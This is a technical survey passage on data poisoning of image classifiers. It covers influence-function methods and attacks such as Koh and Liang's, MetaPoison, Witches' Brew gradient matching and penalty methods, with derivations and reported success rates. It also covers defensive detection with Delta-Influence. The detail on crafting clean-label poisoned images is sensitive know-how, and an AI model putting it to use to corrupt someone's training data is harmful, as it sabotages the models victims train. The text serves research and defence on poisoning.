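Koh and Liang (2017) applied the implicit formula to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They mainly wanted to explain predictions by tracing them to training data, though they also built an attack. They use "influence function" to mean a first-order estimate of how a trained model changes when one training example gets a different weight or a different input. Computing this estimate requires only the final parameters, so it avoids the memory problem of unrolling, but it still relies on the implicit formula's conditions, which neural networks rarely meet.

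### From reweighting an example to altering it

Koh and Liang start from the formula of Cook and Weisberg for the effect of giving an example a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. By the chain rule, the attacker's objective changes at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla_w A^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_w \ell(w^*; x, y).$$

To represent an alteration, they move weight from the original example to an altered copy. Moving all of it replaces $x$ with $x+\delta$, and the estimated change in the parameters is

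$$-H^{-1}\big[\nabla_w \ell(w^*; x+\delta, y) - \nabla_w \ell(w^*; x, y)\big].$$

Their versions have an extra factor of $1/n$ because they average the training loss over $n$ examples instead of summing it. For small $\delta$, the bracket is approximately $M\delta$, which again gives the attacker's gradient $-M^\top H^{-1}\nabla_w A$.

The version with two gradients also covers changes that have no derivative, such as swapping one word for another, because only the weight has to vary smoothly. Koh and Liang pointed this out but did not test an attack on discrete data. The estimate can be poor when the altered example contributes much of the curvature. In the one-parameter regression, moving $x_c$ from 1 to 5 raises the gradient of that example's loss from 1.7 to 22.5, so the formula predicts a slope of $0.7 - 20.8/10 = -1.38$. The refitted slope is about 0.09. The prediction is wrong because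 the formula uses the old Hessian of 10, while moving the point raises the Hessian to 34.

### Solving the linear system with random examples

Conjugate gradient needs a pass over the whole training set at every step. Koh and Liang obtained $H^{-1}\nabla_w A$ much faster with a stochastic method by Agarwal and colleagues, which later papers call LiSSA. Write $b = \nabla_w A$, and let $H_s$ be the Hessian of the loss on one randomly drawn training example. The method starts from $v_0 = b$ and repeats

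$$v_j = b + (I - H_{s_j})\,v_{j-1}.$$

On average, this method sums the same series for the inverse Hessian that appears in truncated unrolling, with the average Hessian and a step size of 1. The user first scales the loss so that no single example has a curvature above 1. Each step then computes one Hessian-vector product on one example, and averaging several runs reduces the noise.

Koh and Liang tested the method on logistic regression with 55,000 images of handwritten digits. Ten runs of 5,000 steps each drew fewer examples in total than the dataset contains, yet the estimated effects of removing images closely matched the results of retraining without them. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

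This sampling noise can be a problem on deeper models. Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, attribute highly inconsistent estimates to random sampling. They used influence functions to remove one class from an image network trained on CIFAR-10. Choosing examples by the network's predicted class probabilities took 900 samples to match the best result random sampling reached with 1,300. The series that the method sums also converges slowly. At a condition number of 1,000, cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 6,900 steps.

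Influence functions can still work when the loss has kinks, at least for a linear SVM. The hinge loss has no curvature away from its kink, so the Hessian doesn't show how close a training point is to it, and the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing points. Koh and Liang kept the trained SVM but used a smooth approximation of the hinge in the influence calculation. The predicted changes then had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes after actual retraining.

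### The attack on an image classifier

For their attack, Koh and Liang used Inception v3, an image network with pre-trained weights, to distinguish dogs from fish. They froze every layer except the last and trained only that layer, on 900 images of each animal. This amounts to fitting a logistic regression to the features $\varphi(x)$ that the frozen layers compute, so the training problem is convex. The Hessian covers only the last layer's parameters. The frozen layers enter through the mixed derivative:

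$$M = \frac{\partial\, \nabla_w \ell}{\partial \varphi}\,\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial x}.$$

The gradient therefore reaches the pixels through the whole network, but it does not pass through the training of the whole network.

For each test image, they picked a training image and altered it over 100 iterations. In each iteration, they moved every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, moved the image back into the permitted set, and retrained the last layer. The permitted changes were so small that the image stayed identical after rounding to the usual 256 brightness levels.

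The unpoisoned classifier was right on 591 of 600 test images. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on 335 of those 591, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. Each of these attacks targeted a single test image with its own altered training set. In a separate attack on 30 photographs of the same dog, one altered training image flipped 16 predictions.

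The frozen layers greatly amplified the changes. The altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class in pixel space, but by about the full average distance in feature space. Ambiguous images worked best because the classifier had a high loss on them. The image used against the 30 photographs showed both a dog and a fish.

Saving the altered images in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase the changes, so an attacker would have to supply unrounded pixel values. The experiment also doesn't test a victim who trains the lower layers, which would change the features. The high success rates are good evidence that the implicit formula works on a convex problem with learned features, but they are little evidence about poisoning a network trained end to end.

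### Three approximations of the bilevel problem

Following this gradient is slow even for linear classifiers. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, compare it with two methods that avoid the parameter response:

- The influence attack follows the gradient above. To save time, it places the poison at only a few distinct positions, with many copies at each. It remained too slow for large datasets and sometimes stopped at poor local optima.
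- The min-max attack relies on minimax duality. It replaces the attacker's objective with the training loss that the learner minimizes, so both sides compete over one number. Under suitable convexity conditions, the maximization and minimization can change places, which leaves a problem that needs no derivative of the trained parameters.
- The KKT attack uses the optimality conditions. The attacker first chooses "decoy" parameters with a high test error and a low training error, then looks for poison that makes the training gradient zero at those parameters. Because the parameters stay fixed during this search, their response never enters the calculation.

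A zero gradient is enough for a linear classifier with a convex loss, but a neural network's training might end elsewhere.

### When the Hessian leaves the response undetermined

Training a whole network breaks the implicit formula's assumptions in several ways. It usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, the Hessian has zero and negative eigenvalues, and many different sets of parameters fit the data equally well. The last problem is the one that two identical features cause in a regression. Its simplest case has two parameters whose sum must match one training number $x$:

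$$L(w; x) = \tfrac12 (w_1 + w_2 - x)^2, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = -\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every pair with $w_1 + w_2 = x$ is a minimum. The Hessian has eigenvalue 2 in the direction $(1, 1)$ and 0 in the direction $(1, -1)$, so it has no inverse. The equation $Hr = -M$ for the response $r$ requires only that $r_1 + r_2 = 1$, which has infinitely many solutions.

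Which of them training produces depends on the optimizer. Plain gradient descent from a fixed start changes both parameters by the same amount, so the response is $(1/2, 1/2)$. If the learning rate for $w_2$ is three times that for $w_1$, the response is $(1/4, 3/4)$. The loss function is the same in both cases, so its derivatives at the minimum don't determine which response is correct. Adam, a common optimizer for neural networks, also scales steps differently for different parameters.

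Whether the difference affects the attack depends on the attacker's objective. If the objective is $w_1 + w_2$, both responses give a gradient of 1. If it is $w_1 - w_2$, plain gradient descent gives 0 and the unequal learning rates give $-1/2$. An attacker who assumed plain gradient descent would then wrongly conclude that this training number has no effect on the objective.

Damping makes the linear system solvable by replacing $H$ with $H + \lambda I$. Here $\lambda$ is a setting of the attacker's calculation and needn't match the learner's regularizer. The estimated response becomes

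$$\frac{1}{2+\lambda}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, each entry is about 0.476. With $\lambda = 2$, each is 0.25, half the response after full training. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the entries approach the answer for plain gradient descent, but no value of $\lambda$ gives $(1/4, 3/4)$. Damping shrinks the response much as stopping early does. After one step of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.25, the response is also 0.25 for each parameter.

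Negative eigenvalues require more damping. In a direction with curvature $-0.1$, the undamped formula multiplies the push from the data by $-10$, so it predicts a large move opposite to the one gradient descent would take. $\lambda$ must exceed the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue to make them all positive. In the image-network experiments in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023), that eigenvalue was about $-5$, while the regularization was around $10^{-4}$. Damping of 5.1 would make every eigenvalue positive, but it would also cut the estimated response in a direction with curvature 0.1 to about 2% of its undamped value.

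Koh and Liang also tried the formula on a small network in which they trained every layer. The network had 2,616 parameters and had not converged after 500,000 steps, and the formula needed damping of 0.01. The predicted effects of removing each of the 100 most influential images still correlated with the measured effects at 0.86.

### Tests against retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked whether that result extends to other networks. They started with a small network trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. They estimated how removing each of the more influential examples would change the loss on one test point, then compared the ranking of these estimates with the ranking from retraining. With weight decay (the squared regularizer), the rank correlation was 0.97. Without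 it, the Hessian was singular and the correlation fell to 0.508, even with damping of 0.001. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The stochastic solver did only slightly worse than the exact inverse, so most of the error on this small problem came from the influence formula.

They then moved to image networks. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and another with a median loss, and compared estimates with retraining for the 40 most influential training images. The rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay were:

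| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Estimates were generally less accurate for deeper networks, and weight decay did not always improve them. Training without it raised the correlation for the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image from 0.42 to 0.69 on ResNet18 but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.09 on LeNet. In another test on the small convolutional network, estimates were good for the most influential training images and much worse for images with lower scores. Good estimates for the top few may be enough for an attacker, who can choose which image to alter.

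The retraining in these tests started from the trained parameters and ran for 6% of the original number of steps. This favours the formula more than retraining from a random start would. Basu and colleagues compared the two kinds of retraining and found similar correlations, but they don't present this comparison for all their networks.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. That result is hard to interpret because removing one image has a tiny effect and the network was still changing. Two more passes over the full training set changed the loss on one of the two test images by 0.679. Noise in the retraining could therefore account for much of the disagreement. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined the metrics and procedures behind such tests because the cause of the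 poor results remained unclear.

### The proximal Bregman response

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates are often accurate, but for something other than retraining. They split the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining starts from the original random parameters (a cold start), while the formula describes changes around the trained ones (a warm start).
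2. Damping penalizes movement away from the trained parameters.
3. If training stopped early, retraining also changes the model by continuing to fit the rest of the data.
4. The formula is linear, while the true response curves.
5. The solver finds only an approximate solution to the linear system.

The first three parts arise because the formula and retraining solve different problems, while the last two are errors in the usual sense. To measure the parts, Bae and colleagues trained each network, deleted each of 20 randomly chosen training examples separately, and compared the networks' outputs on the training set. The first three parts dominated across image, regression and language tasks.

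They define a target that leaves only the last two, the proximal Bregman response. Let $\hat w$ be the parameters where training stopped and $f(w; x)$ the network's output. For removing an example $(x, y)$, the response is

$$\arg\min_w\; \frac1n \sum_i D_i\big(f(w; x_i),\, f(\hat w; x_i)\big) \;-\; \varepsilon\,\ell(w; x, y) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - \hat w\rVert^2 ,$$

with $\varepsilon = 1/n$. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ compares a new output $u$ with the old output $\hat u$. If $\ell_i(u)$ is the loss of output $u$ on example $i$, then

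$$D_i(u, \hat u) = \ell_i(u) - \ell_i(\hat u) - \nabla \ell_i(\hat u)^\top (u - \hat u).$$

For the squared error $\tfrac12(u - y_i)^2$, this is $\tfrac12(u - \hat u)^2$. The first term therefore keeps the network's predictions on the training set close to their original values, whether or not those were correct. The second term raises the loss on the removed example, and the third is the damping. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the minimizer is $\hat w$, even if training stopped early, so the implicit formula has a valid starting point. If an attacker alters an example instead of removing it, the second term becomes $\varepsilon\,[\ell(w; x+\delta, y) - \ell(w; x, y)]$.

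On a subset of the digit images, influence estimates had these linear correlations with the three alternatives:

| Network | Retraining from a cold start | Retraining from a warm start | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

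The individual retraining figures are unreliable because each is based on few deletions, and a randomly chosen image has little effect on the model. Basu and colleagues looked at the most influential images, which helps explain their higher correlations. The match with the proximal response is much stronger, although the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52.

Bae and colleagues conclude that the proximal response can replace retraining in many applications, including data poisoning. This is convincing for finding mislabelled examples, where the user wants to know which examples support a given model's predictions, but less so for poisoning, where the attack has to work on the model that the victim actually trains. In the one-parameter regression, a run that stopped at a slope of 1.10 gave the attacker a gradient with the wrong sign for a fully trained victim. The same gradient is correct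 for a model kept near 1.10, because lowering the slope from there brings it closer to the true value of 1.

### How quickly the estimates expire

Fine-tuning an existing model for a short time is closer to the proximal problem, and Schioppa and colleagues argue that influence functions should be used and tested only in that setting. They prove that the formula locates a nearby stationary point of the altered loss if the Hessian is invertible, even when the loss is not convex, but retraining is not guaranteed to reach that point.

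They also bound how far two training runs can separate when their losses differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. If the runs share the same start and the same batches, the bound has the form

$$\lVert w_T(\varepsilon) - w_T(0)\rVert \;\le\; C\varepsilon\, S\,\big(1 + e^{2BS}\big),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates, $C$ measures how much the change in the loss alters its gradient, and $B$ limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change. For a fixed run, the bound is still proportional to $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't rule out a useful derivative. But the factor in front can become so large that only a minute change in the data stays within the range where a first-order estimate is accurate.

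To see whether real runs behave this way, Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They continued training from an intermediate checkpoint with extra weight on 16 examples and the same random choices as the unaltered run. The distance between the two runs grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

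In another test, they slightly lowered the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn and tracked the loss on 16 test examples, repeating the experiment nine times. For BERT, influence scores predicted the changes in loss well for a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation started lower and also declined. This formula is therefore more likely to give a useful gradient to an attacker who poisons a short fine-tuning run than to one who poisons a long training run, though these tests changed the weights of examples and not their inputs.

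### Better matrices and faster solvers

Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix removes the negative eigenvalues. Let $J_i$ be the derivative of the network's outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $B_i$ the second derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs. The matrix is

$$G = \frac1n \sum_i J_i^\top B_i J_i .$$

$G$ leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs, so it has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in those outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. It still has zero eigenvalues, so the user needs damping.

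A one-parameter model has output $w^2$, a target of 1 and loss $\tfrac12(w^2-1)^2$, and its training has stopped at $w = 0.5$. The Hessian there is $-0.5$, so the implicit formula gives $-2$ for the derivative of $w$ with respect to the target, which means that raising the target would lower $w$. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is 1, gives a derivative of $+1$. The true derivative at the minimum, $w = 1$, is $+0.5$. The replacement corrects the sign, but the size is still wrong because the model hasn't finished training.

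For a large network, solving with $G$ is still expensive. *Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature*, or EK-FAC, makes the solve cheaper by treating each layer separately. The review by Zhu and Cangelosi sets out the calculation for a layer with inputs $a$ and gradients $g$ at its outputs:

1. Average $a a^\top$ and $g g^\top$ over the data. The Kronecker product of these two small matrices, which contains every product of their entries, approximates the layer's block of $G$.
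2. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. Their products provide a set of directions for the layer's weights.
3. Measure the average squared gradient in each of these directions, and use it in place of the eigenvalue that the two small matrices imply.
4. To solve the linear system, express the vector in these directions, divide each coordinate by its measured value plus $\lambda$, and convert back.

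A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of $G$ has $10^{12}$ entries. The two small matrices have two million entries in total. Once they are ready, each solve takes a few matrix multiplications, whereas LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations.

These savings come from ignoring interactions between layers and treating a layer's inputs as independent of its output gradients. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA on large models. But their error bound assumes the approximate matrix has the same eigenvectors as the true one, so it leaves out errors these simplifications can cause.

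In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions, applying it to language models with at least 810 million parameters. They set the damping in each layer to a tenth of the average eigenvalue. They checked the estimates by measuring their correlation with the proximal Bregman response, which can show that the faster solver works but not that the estimates predict retraining. Infusion, a later method for altering training documents, builds on influence estimates.

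### Approximating the training run in segments

A faster solver can't supply information about the optimizer or the order of training. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, recover some of this information with SOURCE, a method that divides the training run into segments and treats the statistics of the gradients and curvature as constant within each one. In their experiments, SOURCE needed six saved checkpoints, whereas exact unrolling would need every step. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that SOURCE also treats gradients and curvature as independent within a segment.

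They derived the method for reweighted examples, but the same idea applies to an altered input. If $H$, $M$ and the learning rate $\eta$ stay constant for $K$ steps, the forward recursion from the previous section has the exact solution

$$R_{\text{end}} = (I - \eta H)^K R_{\text{start}} - \big[I - (I-\eta H)^K\big]H^{-1}M .$$

The first term carries over the response from earlier segments. The second is the implicit formula with a correction for the limited number of steps. In a direction with curvature $\mu$, it replaces the factor $1/\mu$ with

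$$\frac{1 - (1-\eta\mu)^K}{\mu},$$

which approaches $\eta K$ as $\mu$ approaches zero. For a segment of 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, this factor is 1 when the curvature is 1, about 95 when it is 0.001, and 100 when it is zero. The implicit formula would give 1, 1,000 and infinity. The length of training thus takes over the role of damping, so the user no longer has to choose $\lambda$ arbitrarily.

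The method can also include different learning rates for different parameters, which would give the correct response of $(1/4, 3/4)$ in the two-parameter example. Separate segments can represent separate stages of training, which would help an attacker who poisons the pre-training data when the victim later fine-tunes the model on other data. Ordinary influence functions would treat the final parameters as optimal for both datasets.

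To test SOURCE, Bae and Lin's group retrained models on 100 random subsets of the training data, using several random seeds for each. They averaged the results over seeds before comparing them with the predictions, which reduces the noise that affected the ImageNet test. They also removed the examples with the highest scores and checked whether retraining changed a prediction. SOURCE outperformed earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages. But these tests only cover removing examples, so they don't measure how well SOURCE finds which way to move each pixel of one example.

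### Finding the poison behind an attack

Defenders have also used influence scores to try to trace a wrong prediction back to the poisoned examples that caused it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Δ-Influence* on ResNet18 networks trained on images. They tested three attacks: a visible patch, a faint pattern spread over the image, and small alterations to correctly labelled images. In most of the tests, the poison made up 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set or 0.25% of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

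Ranking the training images by their influence on one affected test image often failed to identify the poisoned ones, both with EK-FAC and with TRAK, another fast way to approximate influence. The images flagged using EK-FAC included only a few of the poisoned ones and many clean ones. Removing the flagged images left the attack in place and lowered the model's accuracy.

Li and colleagues obtained better results by measuring how the EK-FAC scores change when they give the affected test image a random label and blur, rotate or recolour it. The scores of poisoned images tend to drop sharply, while those of clean images show no consistent trend. The method flags an image if its score drops far enough under nearly all the transformations. Retraining without the flagged images removed the attacks more effectively than using the other detection methods tested. The journal version, *Delta-Influence*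 (2026), again reports that EK-FAC and TRAK often fail at this task when used directly.

The improvement suggests that influence scores contain useful information even when their ranking is unreliable. A defender has to compare scores across as many as 50,000 images, so moderate errors can push 125 poisoned ones far down the ranking. An attacker who has already chosen an image needs only a direction of change that makes the attack more effective after retraining. Poor detection therefore doesn't prove that the attacker's gradient is useless. To test the gradient directly, one would alter the image along it and retrain the network several times from different random starts.

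## Cheaper substitutes for the gradient in deep networks, 2019 to 2023

Neither exact formula was practical for a large network. Unrolling a whole training run took too much memory or computation, and the implicit formula describes a minimum that networks rarely reach. Even an exact gradient for one run may be a poor guide to the next, because a victim who trains a network from scratch starts from random weights that the attacker doesn't know. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers tried computing only part of the gradient and checked whether the resulting poison still worked after retraining.

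### Two training steps on 24 networks

*MetaPoison*, by Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), describes an attack that makes a network give one chosen test image a chosen wrong label. The attacker slightly alters some training images and leaves their labels correct. The objective $A$ is minus the loss on the chosen test image, computed using the wrong label.

The attacker takes a partly trained surrogate with parameters $w_0$, runs two training steps on clean and altered images together, and differentiates through those two steps. With the backward recursion from the section on unrolling, the gradient is

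$$\frac{dA}{dx_c} = -\eta\, M_1^\top a \;-\; \eta\, M_0^\top (I - \eta H_1)\, a, \qquad a = \nabla_w A(w_2).$$

This two-step approximation keeps two mixed products and one Hessian-vector product. It drops the poison's effect on training before $w_0$ and everything after the second step. The surrogate reached $w_0$ by training on clean data, so its parameters also differ from those of a network trained on the poison from the start. Huang and colleagues justify the short window partly by the truncation bound of Shaban and colleagues, which is weak for non-convex losses.

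They found that poison made on a single surrogate overfits to that network's weights at that epoch and fails to steer a newly initialized network. The attacker wants to raise the average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(w_T(x_c))\big]$$

over the random starting weights and batch orders that the victim might use. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each surrogate supplies one sample of the quantity the attacker needs.

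Suppose an image has two adjustable pixels, and the gradient is $(3, 1)$ on one surrogate network and $(-3, 1)$ on another. Changing the pixels by $s$ times the first gradient, for small $s$, raises the objective by about $10s$ on the first network but lowers it by about $8s$ on the second. The average gradient is $(0, 1)$, and changing the pixels by $s$ times this average raises the objective by about $s$ on both. Averaging loses most of the gain on any one network, but the resulting change also works on others.

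MetaPoison averages over 24 surrogates at different stages of training, from one that is barely trained to one trained for more than 20 epochs (passes over the data). After each update to the poison, every surrogate trains for one more clean epoch. A surrogate that reaches the final epoch starts again from new random weights. Over 60 updates, the poison has to work on networks at every stage of training and from dozens of different random initializations.

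Huang and colleagues count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poisoned image, excluding the surrogates' initial training. Making 500 poisoned images took about six hours on one graphics processor. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) put the total at almost 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, because every unrolled step involves clean data as well as poison. They add that caching and parallel computing can reduce this.

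The main test used CIFAR-10. The attacker altered 500 of the 50,000 training images, all from one class, which amounted to 1% of the training set and 10% of that class. The attacker changed each pixel by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels and slightly shifted the colours. For each of ten target images, Huang and colleagues trained six victim networks from scratch with different random seeds. Between 40% and 90% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the network and the pair of classes, with almost no effect on overall accuracy. The success rate fell most steeply as the share of training images altered dropped from 1% to 0.1%.

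They also tested poison made on one type of network against victims of another type. With 1% of the data altered to make birds look like dogs, the success rates were:

| Network used to make the poison | Six-layer convolutional victim | ResNet20 victim | VGG13 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer convolutional | 90% | 48% | 87% |
| ResNet20 | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| VGG13 | 56% | 26% | 49% |

The choice of surrogate matters a lot. VGG13 works poorly even against other VGG13 networks, perhaps because it lacks batch normalization, a rescaling of activations that the other two surrogates use. Data augmentation (random crops and flips during the victim's training) reduced the attack's success only moderately.

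These results suggested that deep networks are easier to poison than the 2017 experiment had implied, in which ten poisoned digits barely affected a convolutional network. But the two experiments had different goals, and changing the predicted label of one test image requires a much smaller change to the model than lowering its overall accuracy. Huang and colleagues also had fifty times as many poisoned images.

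### Matching gradients at one trained model

Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack cheap enough for ImageNet. If an attacker could insert the target image into the training set with the wrong label, ordinary training would teach the network that label. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but can try to alter other images so that they have the same effect on the parameters. Write

$$q = \nabla_w \ell(w; x_{\text{target}}, y_{\text{adv}}), \qquad p = \sum_{i} \nabla_w \ell(w; x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

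for the gradient of the mislabelled target and the summed gradient of the poisoned images. The attack minimizes

$$\mathcal{B}(\delta) = 1 - \frac{q^\top p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert},$$

which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The parameters $w$ come from one network trained on clean data and stay fixed throughout.

A training step moves the parameters by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the victim's training gradient. To first order, this changes the loss on the mislabelled target by $-\eta\, q^\top g$. If $g$ points within 90 degrees of $q$, this loss falls, so minimizing only the training loss also moves the victim towards the attacker's goal. Geiping and colleagues prove a descent result of this kind for gradient descent with small enough steps.

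The victim's gradient also includes the clean images, so $g = g_{\text{clean}} + p$, and the change is

$$-\eta\,\big(q^\top g_{\text{clean}} + q^\top p\big).$$

The attack controls only the second term. Clean images that resemble the target have the correct label, and their gradient usually opposes the poison's. The poison is most likely to work late in training, when the network already fits the clean images and their gradient is small.

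To improve the match, the attacker differentiates $\mathcal{B}$ with respect to the pixels of a poisoned image. Because $w$ is fixed, $q$ is constant and only $p$ varies:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{B}}{\partial \delta_i} = -\frac{1}{\lVert p\rVert}\, M_i^\top \left( \frac{q}{\lVert q\rVert} - c\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert} \right),$$

where $c$ is the cosine and $M_i$ is the mixed derivative for that image. This one mixed product is all that remains of the differentiation through training. The term with $c$ removes the part of the change that would only lengthen $p$ without turning it.

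With $\nabla_w A = -q$, the implicit formula would give $M_i^\top H^{-1} q$. When $c$ is zero, gradient matching moves the image along $M_i^\top q$, so it keeps the mixed derivative and replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. Differentiating through a single training step gives the same direction.

Dropping the Hessian can reverse the sign of a pixel's estimated effect. Suppose the model has two parameters with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, that $q = (1, 1)$, and that brightening a pixel changes the poison's gradient by $(1, -0.2)$. Gradient matching gives $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, so the attacker brightens the pixel. The implicit formula gives $0.1 - 2 = -1.9$, so the attacker should darken it. Which is right depends on how long the victim trains. With constant curvature and a learning rate of 0.01, brightening helps the attacker after 10 steps but hurts after 100, because the low-curvature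 parameter has had more time to change.

The attack also assumes that gradients aligned at one trained model stay aligned throughout the victim's training. Ideally, the poison's gradient would match the target's at every $w$ the victim passes through. Geiping and colleagues consider an exact match infeasible because gradient sizes vary so much during training, so they match only directions. But their objective uses a single $w$, from a different run, and does not enforce alignment at any other. The descent result applies only to steps where the gradients are aligned, so only experiments can support the assumption.

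To help the poison carry over, they randomly shift, crop and flip the images while optimizing them. They also restart from several random perturbations and keep the best match. Averaging over several surrogate models gave a modest further gain, but they left it out on ImageNet to save computation. For small, thin networks, matching the gradients' lengths as well as their directions worked better than cosine similarity, which compares only directions.

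The calculation takes about as long as one epoch of training. It needs the poisoned images and one trained model, but not the rest of the training set. On ImageNet, the attack made a ResNet-34 trained from scratch misclassify a target by altering 0.1% of the training images by less than 8 brightness levels per pixel. Geiping and colleagues describe it as the first poisoning method to cause targeted errors in modern networks trained from scratch on the full dataset.

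However, 0.1% of ImageNet is about as many images as one of its 1,000 classes contains. The attack takes its images from the class whose label the attacker wants the target to receive, so the attacker would need to control nearly that whole class. The attacker also knew the victim's architecture, although not its starting weights, batches or augmentation. Later researchers adapted gradient matching to text, where words can't change by small amounts.

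### Replacing training with a penalty

Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, kept the inverse Hessian in the gradient but avoided solving a linear system for it. They let the attacker adjust the parameters along with the poison and penalize any departure from the condition that training imposes. For poisoning, the problem becomes

$$\min_{x_c,\, w}\; -A(x_c, w) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert \nabla_w L(w; x_c)\rVert^2 .$$

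The second term is zero when the training gradient is zero. Increasing $\gamma$ forces the optimized parameters closer to a stationary point of the training loss.

At the $w$ that minimizes this expression for a fixed $x_c$, the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, so

$$\gamma\, H\, \nabla_w L = \nabla_w A, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma\,\nabla_w L = H^{-1}\nabla_w A .$$

The right-hand side is the vector $v$ that the implicit method finds with conjugate gradient. Here, the small leftover training gradient supplies it. The derivative with respect to the poison is then

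$$-\nabla_{x_c}A + \gamma\, M^\top \nabla_w L = -\big(\nabla_{x_c} A - M^\top H^{-1}\nabla_w A\big),$$

which is minus the implicit gradient. The unknown $\gamma$ has cancelled. The remaining error comes from evaluating the formula at slightly wrong parameters.

In the one-parameter regression from earlier sections, with $x_c = 1$, the results are:

| Penalty strength $\gamma$ | Slope | Attacker's gradient |
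|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.0778 |
| 1 | 0.697 | 0.0725 |
| 10 | 0.6997 | 0.0721 |
| Exact solution | 0.7 | 0.0720 |

The method alternates between several steps on $w$ and one on $x_c$, and gradually raises $\gamma$. Each step on $w$ requires a Hessian-vector product, and memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. In Mehra and Hamm's tests, it ran about twice as fast as solving the linear system approximately. Starting with too large a $\gamma$ weakened the attack, because the updates then went mainly toward satisfying the training condition.

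Networks violate the assumptions behind the derivation. A zero training gradient can also occur at a maximum or a saddle point, so Mehra and Hamm add some of the ordinary training loss to the updates of $w$. Poisoning has a bigger problem when many parameter settings fit the data equally well. The method then searches for the one that most favours the attacker, although nothing in the victim's training selects for it. In the earlier example where only the sum of two parameters mattered, an attacker who wanted to raise their difference could increase one and decrease the other by the same amount indefinitely without penalty.

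The poisoning experiments don't test how serious this is, because the attacked models were small and convex. One was a regularized logistic regression trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, with 60 poisoned images added. Accuracy fell from 87% to about 68%, while random label flips lowered it to about 85%. An attack that solved the linear system approximately lowered it to 67%. The unrolled method of Muñoz-González and colleagues gave 79%, but Mehra and Hamm took that figure from the 2017 paper instead of rerunning the attack.

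In the other experiment, they added one slightly altered image to the dog and fish photographs used by Koh and Liang and retrained only the top layer of a fixed network. Their attack needed smaller changes to the image than an earlier one that makes the poisoned image's features resemble the target's. The same paper applies the penalty method to networks with up to 36 million parameters, but to find mislabelled data. This shows that the calculation can scale, but not that the resulting poison would work on a large network trained from scratch.

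### Generating poison to lower overall accuracy

For indiscriminate attacks on networks, Lu and colleagues went back to the implicit formula in 2022. Total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) alternates ordinary training steps for the learner with steps for the attacker along

$$-M^\top H^{-1}\nabla_w A,$$

and uses conjugate gradient for the inverse. It keeps every factor in the formula but drops the requirement that training has finished. The default is 20 training steps for each attack step.

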